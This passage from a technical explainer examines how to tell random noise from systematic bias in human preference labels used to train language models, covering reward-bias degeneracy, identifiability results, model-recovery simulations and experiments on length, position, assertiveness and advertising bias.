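- They called 14 cases *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.
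- They attributed 4 cases to *measurement artifacts*, such as confusion about the task. One annotator gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the question.
- They classified 1 case as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

These cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected only those whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Calculating that rate would also require the number of identical repeats with similar scores. The categories are also interpretations. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but they had used the type of content to help decide the category. They acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

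A rater's comparisons can be stable even when their ratings aren't. If someone scores two answers at 90 and 80 one day and at 65 and 55 the next, both scores have fallen by 25 points, but the rater still prefers the first answer.

PluriHarms contains similar prompts but no identical repeats. The 673 observations came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. A 15-point difference could therefore be correct, so the 36% rate is a misleading measure of inconsistency. In the three pairs that a researcher judged equivalent, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

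| Equivalent pair | Differences above 30 points | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

The last two pairs have similar rates of large differences, but their average differences are far apart. For the app prompts, individual differences nearly cancelled out, so both wordings would get about the same average with more annotators. For the reactor prompts, annotators rated the first wording 15 points higher on average, and adding more annotators wouldn't remove that difference. The wording may have biased them, or they may have seen a real difference, since only the first prompt mentions ignoring alarms.

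### Do inconsistent annotators give milder ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, than the more consistent half did. The correlation between inconsistency and mean rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a common average. If so, treating all annotators alike would make the combined ratings too lenient.

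This analysis instead measures inconsistency by how much each annotator's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy. It divides that variation by the variation within random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means that the person rates all prompts on a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes little difference. No prompt is repeated, so a high ratio may reflect careful distinctions between prompts. For example, someone who rates requests for prevention advice differently from requests for dangerous instructions would seem less consistent than someone who gives every self-harm prompt 100.

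The scale's upper limit could also produce the link. Suppose two annotators make no random errors and rank the prompts in the same order, but the stricter one adds 30 points to each rating, up to the maximum of 100. On each of three serious themes, the milder annotator gives five prompts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The stricter one gives them 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, which barely vary. On a fourth, mild theme, the milder annotator's ratings run from 0 to 40 and the stricter one's from 30 to 70.

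The average inconsistency ratio is then 0.27 for the milder annotator and 0.15 for the stricter one. Dividing by each person's overall variation doesn't solve the problem, because the ceiling compresses ratings on serious themes more than ratings across all themes. But the effect depends on the mix of prompts. With one serious theme and three mild ones, the stricter annotator has the higher ratio, 0.31 compared with 0.27. The ceiling is therefore only a possible explanation. Researchers could test it by repeating the analysis on prompts that few people rated near 0 or 100.

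Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, with ratings above 50 counted as harmful. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the remaining annotators were more accurate. Removing the half of a group that gives lower ratings would change some verdicts even if both halves were equally reliable.

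After adjustment for personal characteristics such as age and politics, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, and differences between annotators accounted for only about 11%. This kind of inconsistency therefore depends more on the theme than on the annotator, and dismissing a few annotators would leave most of it in place.

### Could noise models or inattention explain the inconsistency?

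Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of inconsistent answers need different treatment, in reply to the objection that better noise models could handle these inconsistencies. They accept that such models exist, for example ones that give each rater or item its own parameters. But they would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences on the spot, and correct the task if it confuses people. A low β could describe all three kinds of answers without showing which remedy to use.

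This is a good argument for finding out why answers vary, but a less convincing one for discarding unstable comparison labels. If raters choose between two greetings almost at random, their labels correctly suggest that the greetings are about equally good, and discarding those labels would remove that information.

Ghafouri and colleagues add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards milder ratings. But their evidence is the 13-point link, which may have other causes. A uniform tendency towards mild ratings would also not affect comparisons, because if an annotator rates every prompt 13 points lower, the difference between any two prompts stays the same.

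Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because they remained among annotators who passed attention checks and answered clear items consistently, and because they varied with wording and content. This makes constant inattention unlikely, but people who pass a few checks can still lose concentration later. People might also score greetings, which made up many of the 44 cases, without much thought.

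## Can model fit tell a noisy rater from a biased one?

When answer A wins 38% of the labels against answer B, A may be better and the raters may overvalue B's length, or B may be slightly better and the raters may only be noisy. If all raters share the bias and it depends only on the items, both explanations predict the same label frequencies for every pair, so labels on other pairs can't distinguish them.

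### How a shared bias hides in the reward

Under the model with a bias term, the log-odds of preferring A to B are:

log-odds = β × [r(A) − r(B)] + b × [x(A) − x(B)]

Grouping the terms by item gives the same number in another form:

log-odds = β × [r′(A) − r′(B)], where r′ = r + (b/β) × x

The second line describes an unbiased rater whose reward is r′. It gives every label on every pair the same probability as the first line does, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two. A model can also put part of the bias in the reward and leave the rest in b. The table shows three explanations of the same labels, with β = 1.

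| Answer | Length | Reward if b = 1.5 | Reward if b = 0.5 | Reward if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Under all three explanations, A beats B in 38% of labels, B beats C in 38%, and A beats C in 27%. But A is the best answer under the first explanation, as good as the others under the second, and the worst under the third. Adding a lapse rate doesn't help, because it changes all three sets of predictions in the same way. A penalty on large rewards would lead the fit to one explanation, but the penalty would determine which one, not the labels.

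*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves this result for any reward function and calls it the reward-bias degeneracy. The method adds BARP's bias terms to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The labels can't determine how much of a shared preference counts as quality, so the developer has to decide, a choice Ferrara and colleagues describe as normative. By default, the method keeps the preferred feature about as common as it was in the model's outputs before this training, but the developer can set a different target.

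Style control produced a single length coefficient on Chatbot Arena only because it gives each chatbot one strength for all its answers. If the model gave each answer its own reward, the coefficient could take any value without changing the fit.

### What comparisons still determine

A position effect depends on the side of the screen where an item appears, not on the item itself, so adjusting the items' rewards can't account for it. Swapping the items reveals the effect, as with Omar, who tends to choose whichever item is on the left.

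Comparisons also determine how raters' biases differ. Suppose two raters both have a β of 1 and judge the same pair, in which B is one unit longer. The first picks A 62% of the time and the second 38%, so their log-odds of picking A are 0.5 and −0.5. The reward difference is the same for both, so subtracting one rater's log-odds from the other's cancels it and shows that the second rater's bias towards length is greater by 1. Their individual biases could still be 0.5 and 1.5, 0 and 1, or −0.5 and 0.5, each with a different reward difference.

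For this to work across a whole workforce, the raters must form a connected group. Ferrara and colleagues link two raters if both judged a pair in which only one answer had the feature, and they require a chain of such links between any two raters. The developer also has to know who gave each label. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of preference learning, cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise comparisons.

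If raters have different β values, the comparisons determine differences in b/β, the bias measured in units of reward. Suppose Kim has a β of 1, Lee has a β of 0.5, and both have a b of 1.5. When A is better by 1 and B is longer by 1, Kim picks A 38% of the time and Lee 27%. If neither were biased and Kim still picked A 38% of the time, Lee would pick A 44% of the time. The labels therefore show that length affects Lee more than Kim, relative to quality. A developer who assumed that both had the same b could calculate that b is 1.5. But the labels would fit equally well if Lee wanted longer answers than Kim does.

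### Armstrong and Mindermann's general result

The equivalence between reward and bias is a special case of a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe for behaviour in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. They assume that an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the problem doesn't come from a shortage of data.

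Even this observer can't rule out any reward, because for every conceivable reward there is a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour. An AI system that picks one compatible reward and maximises it could do at least half as badly, by the person's true reward, as the worst possible outcome.

A scientist would normally respond by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and show that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. Applied to a rater, these are:

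- The rater wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce these labels.
- The rater wants exactly what they choose and never makes a mistake.
- The rater wants the opposite of what they choose and gets it wrong every time.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these explanations add only a few lines of code to that minimum. Reversing the sign of the true reward and adjusting the planner to match also adds almost no code. An explanation that people would find reasonable needs much more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for wine and why the effect is stronger for chocolate.

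Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge two weak points in the argument. They conjecture that the reasonable explanation is more complex, and support this with qualitative arguments rather than a proof. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Their result therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

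They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people want or how they go wrong that observation alone can't supply. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. In one of the paper's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his is better. Her behaviour in other hands would probably show which she wants, but only to someone who already assumes a lot about how people pursue money and affection. BoRaEM's positive starting value for every rater's β is also a normative assumption.

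### Learning the bias from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows every logically possible planner, however implausible, so a few modest assumptions might be enough in practice. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some undervalued the future, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged how likely a move was to go wrong. The study also included an optimal person and a noisier version of everyone, making twelve types in all.

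The researchers trained a neural network to model how the simulated people planned, then used it to infer rewards from behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. In one version of the method, they also gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In another, they gave it none of the rewards but initialised it as an optimal planner, assuming that people are close to optimal. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that an agent earned by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over the twelve types.

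| Method | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that people are noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias, with most rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the bias with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The assumptions made a very large difference. Without them, the agent earned 2.6% for each of the twelve types, which suggests that the inferred reward hardly depended on the behaviour. Everything the network learned had probably gone into the planner, a result much like the absurd explanation in which the person wants nothing.

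Shah and colleagues nevertheless call their findings mixed, because the neural network planned imprecisely. For people without random noise, an exact calculation that ignored their biases did better than the learned planner that was given most of the rewards. With overconfident people, for example, the exact calculation earned 97.5% and the learned planner earned 82.1%. The exact calculation was much less reliable for noisy people, and earned only 8.7% with those who were noisy but otherwise unbiased.

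Knowing some of the true rewards also helps with comparison labels, because a developer can include pairs in which the better answer is already known. But assuming that raters are close to optimal can make the problem worse. If raters usually choose the longer answer, their choices are closest to optimal if longer answers are better, so the assumption favours treating the bias as part of the reward.

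Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use another kind of extra information to solve a different problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. In their model, each response has an average reward and its own level of noise. As with β, comparisons alone don't fix the scale. They prove that two yes-or-no labels per response, showing whether it passes a lower and a higher quality threshold, are enough to determine both the reward and the noise. Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, the response has an average reward of 1 and a noise level of 1.

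This fixes the scale but doesn't remove bias. In their experiments on real preference data, Fang and colleagues applied the thresholds to scores from existing reward models or from judges. If those scores are biased towards long answers, the rewards will be too.

### Tests that a noisy-rational rater can fail

Model fit can't reveal a bias that the reward already includes, but it can show that the noisy-rational model is wrong. If A, B and C each have one reward and β is constant, the log-odds for A over C must equal the log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) checked this rule on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 non-tied votes, but under the rule, the two models' results against other chatbots implied only 60.3%.

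The same pattern appeared across the data. With ties excluded, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, which turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. The evidence against a single β is strong. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 177.6 for three added parameters, and about 8 would be enough to reject a single β at the 5% level. In a smaller set of votes from a year later, the same three multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. As a check, the multiplier for unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other was 0.99.

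Bakshi and colleagues suggest that similar answers are easier to compare because they differ in fewer details. They add that differences between voters could also produce the effect, and that the Arena data can't separate the two explanations. Suppose half of voters have a bias of 2 towards a chatty style and the other half have a bias of 2 against it. If two sibling models have the same style and one is better by 1, it wins 73% of the votes. If two unrelated models also differ by one unit of style, the better one wins only 61%, the average of 95% in one half and 27% in the other. Rejecting a constant β therefore doesn't show whether voters have opposing biases or find some pairs easier to judge.

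Another test is to look for preference cycles, in which a single rater's labels favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Chance alone often produces cycles when there are few labels. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a β of 1 and one label per pair, about 13% of triples form a cycle. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' film preferences, therefore compares the observed share of cycles with the share in simulations from a fitted Bradley-Terry model.

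*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a stricter test that doesn't depend on the logistic curve. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This holds for any model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each. Chawla, Thompson and Young asked seven language models to compare items such as jokes, city populations and moral dilemmas. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than random error could explain. They remained when the wording and the order of the items were held fixed.

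Chawla and colleagues propose that each model's choices mix several consistent rankings. Groups of people can produce cycles this way. If a third of raters rank the items A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, even though every rater is consistent. A cycle in pooled labels may therefore come from differences in taste rather than error.

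A bias that every rater shares passes both tests, because r′ still assigns one score to each item. In the example with A, B and C, the biased labels follow the addition rule exactly and contain no more cycles than random error would produce. The Bradley-Terry model could therefore fit a company's labels perfectly even if every rater had the same strong bias.

Errors that persist on easy pairs are also evidence against the plain model, but a shared bias can make it hard to tell which pairs are easy. If the fitted reward includes a bias towards length, two answers may differ greatly in fitted reward because one is both longer and better, or because one is so much longer that its length outweighs its lower quality. A rater who chooses the longer answer in the second case makes an error, but the choice is correct according to the fitted reward. To find such errors, the developer needs a standard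 of correctness that doesn't come from the labels.

### Averaging bias: a test with an outside standard

Checking whether a summary is faithful to its source provides such a standard. A summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence, so one unsupported sentence should fail it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people apply this rule, using four public datasets in which humans labeled only whether the whole summary was faithful. They had five language models score each sentence separately, then compared the human labels with the lowest sentence score, which follows the rule, and with the average score, which gives partial credit.

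An unbiased rater's labels should correlate more strongly with the lowest score than with the average. In two of the datasets, the human labels correlated more strongly with the average, and this was true for each of the five judges. With the largest judge on HaluEval, for example, the correlations were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest score. In the other two datasets, the average had the higher correlation for three of the five judges.

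Mistakes by the judges could cause the same pattern, because a single false alarm changes the lowest score much more than the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often the judges could be wrong before the test became invalid. In a manual check of 492 sentences, every judge's error rate was below this limit. They also reviewed sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries that people had called faithful. Between 50% and 89% of these sentences were unfaithful, depending on the dataset.

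This is good evidence that the human labels don't follow the strict rule, but it doesn't show that people average. Suppose a rater applies the rule correctly but overlooks each false sentence half the time. This rater passes a summary with one false sentence 50% of the time and a summary with three 12.5% of the time, so the labels partly track the share of false sentences. A clearer explanation of the rule would help a rater who averages, but one who overlooks errors needs more time or fewer sentences to check.

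Passing the test wouldn't show that labels are unbiased either. When Zhang and colleagues simulated labels for a perfect judge on one dataset, 60% of the labels came from averaging, but the average's correlation was only 0.03 higher. On another dataset, the two correlations were equal when 40% of the labels came from averaging.

### A model-recovery study

Before trusting a comparison between rater models, a researcher can run a *model-recovery study* to test whether the comparison identifies the model that generated the labels. The researcher simulates labels from a noisy-rational rater and from a biased one, fits both models to each dataset, and counts how often the true model scores better. The simulations should have the same number of raters, pairs and labels as the real data, since a method that works with 500 labels per rater may fail with 20.

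Suppose the biased rater has a β of 1 and a b of 0.5. In every pair, one answer is better by 1, and that answer is one unit longer than the other in half of the pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. The biased rater picks the better answer 82% of the time when it is longer and 62% when it is shorter. The noisy rater is equally accurate in both cases. Because the bias model has an extra parameter, Akaike's criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models, selects it only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. The table shows approximately how often the criterion selects the true model.

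| Labels | Noisy rater, rewards known | Biased rater, rewards known | Noisy rater, rewards fitted | Biased rater, rewards fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 84% | 78% | 100% | 0% |
| 500 | 84% | over 99% | 100% | 0% |

If the rewards are known, the comparison works well with enough labels. A stricter criterion would mistake the noisy rater for a biased one less often, but it would miss more biases. If the model also has to fit a reward for each answer, the bias term can't improve the fit, so the comparison always favors the noisy-rational model, even when a biased rater produced the labels. A researcher who simulated only noisy raters would see the comparison give the right answer every time and could wrongly conclude that the method works.

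The choice of simulated rater also matters. *ABC-Align* (2026) creates a biased teacher by adding a component to the true reward and having the teacher always choose the option with the higher total. The researchers know the teacher is biased because they have the true reward, but anyone who saw only the comparisons would conclude that it was extremely rational, with a β too high to estimate.

Published recovery tests can also leave out the most important quantity, the error shared by all the estimates. Ferrara and colleagues gave 60 simulated raters biases towards answers signed with particular names. The estimates of the two biases correlated with the true values at 0.95 and 0.98, but a correlation stays the same if every estimate is wrong by the same amount. A version of the model with the same biases for all raters gave an estimate of 0.62 to 0.68 for the second bias, although the true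 average was 1.13. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the shortfall to raters with opposite biases, whose votes partly cancelled out.

A recovery test also shows only how well a method works under the simulated conditions. Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four hidden rankings well from simulated data, but did worse with five. On real data, their method estimated the equivalent of nearly five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B's moral choices, so that estimate is less dependable than the lower ones.

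### Does better prediction show what the parameters mean?

Researchers often choose between models by *held-out likelihood*, the probability that each model gives to labels left out of the fit. This guards against overfitting, but two models that agree on the probability of every label will also score the same on new labels of the same kind. Models that aren't equivalent can also score almost the same, as happened on FaceAge.

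When one model predicts better, the improvement may not come from the feature it is named for. Bakshi and colleagues added four to six parameters for how closely chatbots are related, and the new model predicted held-out votes better than the plain one. Most of the gain came from predicting ties, and a smaller part came from better odds between related chatbots. Someone who saw only the total improvement could easily credit the wrong parameters.

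Results from Shah and colleagues show that choosing a method by its predictive accuracy can mean choosing one that infers a nearly useless reward. They tested how well each method predicted an optimal person's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. The network that learned the bias without any help predicted best, at 72.4% of moves, but an agent using its inferred reward earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. The exact calculation predicted just 25.7% of moves, partly because several moves are often equally good, but an agent using its inferred reward earned 98.1%.

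## Which experiments can tell noise from bias?

A developer can tell noise from bias by editing one of the answers. In the running example, A wins 38% of the labels against a longer answer B. Either A is better by 1 and the raters overvalue B's extra length by 1.5, or the raters are only noisy and B is better by 0.5. Suppose the developer cuts B to A's length without removing anything useful and shows the new pair to other raters. A's share rises to 73% if the raters were biased and stays at 38% if they were only noisy.

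Ordinary labels can't provide this contrast because each answer comes in only one length. The edit produces two versions of B with different lengths and the same reward. When both versions face A, everything except the bias cancels:

log-odds(A beats short B) − log-odds(A beats long B) = b × [x(long B) − x(short B)]

The developer should randomly assign raters to the versions. Otherwise the raters who saw the short version might be more careful, and that would also change the win rate.

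However, random assignment can't make the two versions equally good. If the cut removed a useful example, the estimate of b includes the loss of quality. The claim that quality stayed the same is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but it is narrow, and an expert can check it by reading both versions.

### Swapped positions and identical answers

Swapping the positions of the two answers is the safest edit because it doesn't change their text. Unlike a noisy-rational rater, a rater with a position bias picks answer B more often on one side than on the other. The results can still be misleading if the same rater judges both orders and remembers the earlier choice.

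The number of choices that change after a swap is not enough to detect a position bias. In *LLMAdBench*, a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of the answers shown to eight AI judges. The judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of comparisons on average, and the most stable judge did so in 24%. A judge that answers partly at random would also be inconsistent, but its errors would favour both positions equally, while a position bias would favour one of them. Repeating some comparisons without a swap would show how often verdicts change by chance.

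Order also matters when people listen to answers. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports a recency bias of 2.6 points among 46 participants who rated spoken responses, which fell to 2.3 points after adjusting for how good the audio sounded. Length also had a positive effect, with a coefficient of 3.3 after the same adjustment. Playing a response later doesn't improve it, so the order effect is a bias if the order was random, but the length effect could reflect useful content.

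If raters compare two identical answers, the reward difference is known to be zero, so a noisy-rational rater picks each side half the time at any β, or calls a tie if the form allows it. Omar, whose bias towards the left answer is c = 1.5, picks it 82% of the time. Identical answers have the same length and tone, so this test can't detect a bias towards a particular length or tone, but it can detect biases towards things outside the text, such as the name of the model that supposedly wrote each answer. Raters who notice the repetition may click anywhere, and the test then exaggerates habits that matter less on real pairs.

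### Longer versions of an answer

To test for length bias, a developer has to change the text. The answers that clinicians preferred were longer, which Elhassan and colleagues interpret as a verbosity bias, but they didn't assign the lengths, so the longer answers may have differed in other ways. The extra comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, the study of legal work, come closer to an experiment.

The original study used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so the study couldn't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. For the extra comparisons, the researchers kept each "excellent" document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one. If the weaker document had been 300 words shorter than the excellent one, the new version was meant to be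 about 300 words longer. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs then made 300 judgments of the new ones, in random order.

If the lawyers were noisy-rational and the new versions were no better than the old ones, the excellent documents should have kept winning 70.3% of the time, but they won only 43.7%. Their log-odds of winning fell from 0.86 to −0.25. The calculation that separated Omar's position bias from his judgement applies here too. Half the difference between the two log-odds, 0.56, is the effect of length, and half their sum, 0.30, is the effect of everything else. Without a length difference, the excellent documents would win about 57% of the time.

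*JudgmentBench* reaches a similar figure by splitting the percentages instead of the log-odds. It attributes about 66% of the original advantage to length (interval roughly 44% to 94%), but warns that this may not all be bias, because the rewriting could have changed the documents' quality. The test would be stronger if experts scored the old and new versions of the weaker document separately for substance, and if some lawyers judged a version rewritten at its original length, which would measure the effect of rewriting alone.

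In the original comparisons, the excellent or better document won 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with no clear trend in between. The lawyers may therefore have responded to which document was longer and not to how much longer it was. If so, the usual bias term, b × [x(A) − x(B)], has the wrong form, because it assumes that doubling the gap doubles the effect on the log-odds.

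Another design varies length and information separately. In *When More Words Say Less* (2026), participants chose between two descriptions of an image, imagining that they couldn't see it. A long description could contain less information than a short one, and the instructions warned participants about this because people often use length as a shortcut. The warning is sensible for collecting good labels, but it may hide the bias that unwarned raters have. A researcher could give the warning to half the participants at random. If it reduced the effect of length, at least part of that effect probably came from raters using length as a shortcut.

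### Assertive answers and perceived errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the tone of answers by giving five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained, so the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error.

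| Style | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstates the request, crowdworkers | Misstates the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. A tendency to trust assertive answers explains this reversal. Random inattention doesn't, because it would have led crowdworkers to overlook the same share of errors in every style.

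The instructions did not hold quality fixed. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% normally. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main results. This may have removed the harder questions from the cautious group, although they report similar conclusions with refusals included.

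The argument therefore depends on the researchers' own checks. Without them, the low error count for authoritative answers could have meant that those answers were more accurate. But 300 answers across five styles, two of which varied the complexity of the language, is only about 60 per style. The gap between the researchers' error count and the crowdworkers' lower count was 17 points larger for authoritative answers than for cautious ones, with a rough 95% interval of 2 to 32 points.

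The experiment doesn't give a value for b because it measured perceived errors, not choices between answers. More assertive answers got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues note that good answers may simply seem more assertive.

### Questions with known answers

A developer can avoid the problem of equal quality by using questions with known answers. The suspected feature should vary independently of correctness. If the feature is length, the correct answer should be the longer one in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the rest. A noisy-rational rater is equally accurate in both halves. The biased rater from the model-recovery study, with a b of 0.5, picks the correct answer 82% of the time when it is longer and 62% when it is shorter, a difference that the overall accuracy of 72% would not reveal.

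The test assumes that correctness is the only relevant difference between the two responses, but a rater might reasonably prefer a helpful explanation with a trivial error to a correct one-word answer. It also assumes that raters treat test questions like ordinary ones, which is doubtful if the tests are easy to recognise. Many tasks, such as giving advice, have no agreed answer.

Developers more often use questions with known answers to check attention, but raters can pass these checks and still make systematic errors. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a normal answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors and contradictions. Answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false, and the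 instructions had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a general impression of the answer and let it affect every score.

### A second judgment after more time

Giving raters more time, or asking them to check facts, should reduce random errors and may also reduce bias that comes from taking shortcuts. The two explanations of A's 38% win rate then predict opposite changes. If B is better and the raters are only noisy, doubling β lowers A's win rate to 27%. If A is better and checking halves the bias towards length, A's win rate rises to 56%.

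The test fails if checking makes raters more consistent without changing how much they value length relative to quality, because A's share then falls to 27% under both explanations. Checking can also change what raters look for. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just searched for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. This might be an improvement, or the error list might have drawn attention away from other qualities.

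People who are asked to judge the same pair again may also defend their first choice whether or not they still agree with it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested this with 50 participants who compared AI-written texts. The researchers secretly swapped each participant's chosen response for the rejected one four times, and 39 participants noticed none of the swaps. Some gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered it without noticing the swap. Because a rater who confirms a label has not necessarily judged the answers again, it is safer to assign different raters at random to the short and long time limits.

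*VariErr NLI* (2024) uses second judgments to separate errors from real disagreement. Four annotators labelled the logical relation between the sentences in each pair and explained each label. They later reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it now rejected it, and as a valid difference of interpretation if they stood by it. This can catch slips and misreadings but, like an ordinary retest, is less useful against a lasting bias. Reading other people's explanations could also persuade an annotator to abandon a good label.

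### The same comparisons with and without an advertising label

Ai and colleagues changed what raters knew about a text. They matched each of 258 chatbot conversations to an advertisement and placed the advertisement before the chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs, with the left and right positions randomised. The raters judged the same comparisons in two conditions, with the advertisement labelled "Sponsored" and with no label. The table shows the fitted scores for overall preference at three of the four positions. The scores for all four positions add up to 1 in each condition.

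| Position of the advertisement | No label | Labelled "Sponsored" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

The label reversed the order of the two most popular positions. Leaving ties aside, the scores imply that the late position beats the end position 56% of the time without a label and 41% of the time with one.

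The preferences were highly reproducible in both conditions. Ai and colleagues repeatedly split the conversations into random halves, fitted the four scores to each half and correlated the results. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, the *split-half reliability* was 0.966 without the label and 0.975 with it. But the same twelve people rated both halves, so any bias they had would appear in both and raise the reliability.

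The raters also had to pass two attention checks, on which version showed the advertisement earlier and what the advertisement said. A rater can pass both and still be influenced by how well an advertisement blends in.

Changing the label is a cleaner comparison than moving the advertisement, because a language model reworded the advertisement to suit each position. The label clearly affected the raters' choices, but this doesn't show whether they were biased with the label or without it. Raters without the label may have preferred advertisements that were harder to recognise, which a company could exploit. Or they may have correctly judged that the unlabelled advertisement read smoothly late in the answer, while the label made it an interruption. To choose between these explanations, a developer has to decide whether a good answer should make advertising obvious.

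### Changes in the rater's state

A rater's judgement may also depend on working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material could change which answers raters prefer. They call a sustained change of this kind a *rater state shift*, and a shift that affects the recorded labels a *rater state confound*. If raters who share the same conditions change together, the result is *correlated rater state bias*.

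They predict that strained raters would increasingly favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional reassurance, and delay practical advice. If a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises their probability of choosing such an answer by δ, the average win rate of these answers rises by f × δ. With an f of 20% and a δ of 15 percentage points, a 50% win rate becomes 53%.

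Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. One is that a rater's preference for reassurance grows with their total exposure to distressing content, which can only be tested with companies' records of individual raters. The other four are about how trained models behave. For example, they predict that models give excessive reassurance mostly when answering people in distress, and rarely when answering factual questions.

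The proposed audit would give a model 200 prompts in four categories, collect at least five answers to each, and measure features such as the ratio of reassurance to advice. A planned pilot would apply it to three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. The pilot is meant to test whether the measurements are reliable. It can't show that raters' states caused any pattern it finds. So far the framework includes no measurements of raters. Its evidence about working conditions comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference labelling is limited.

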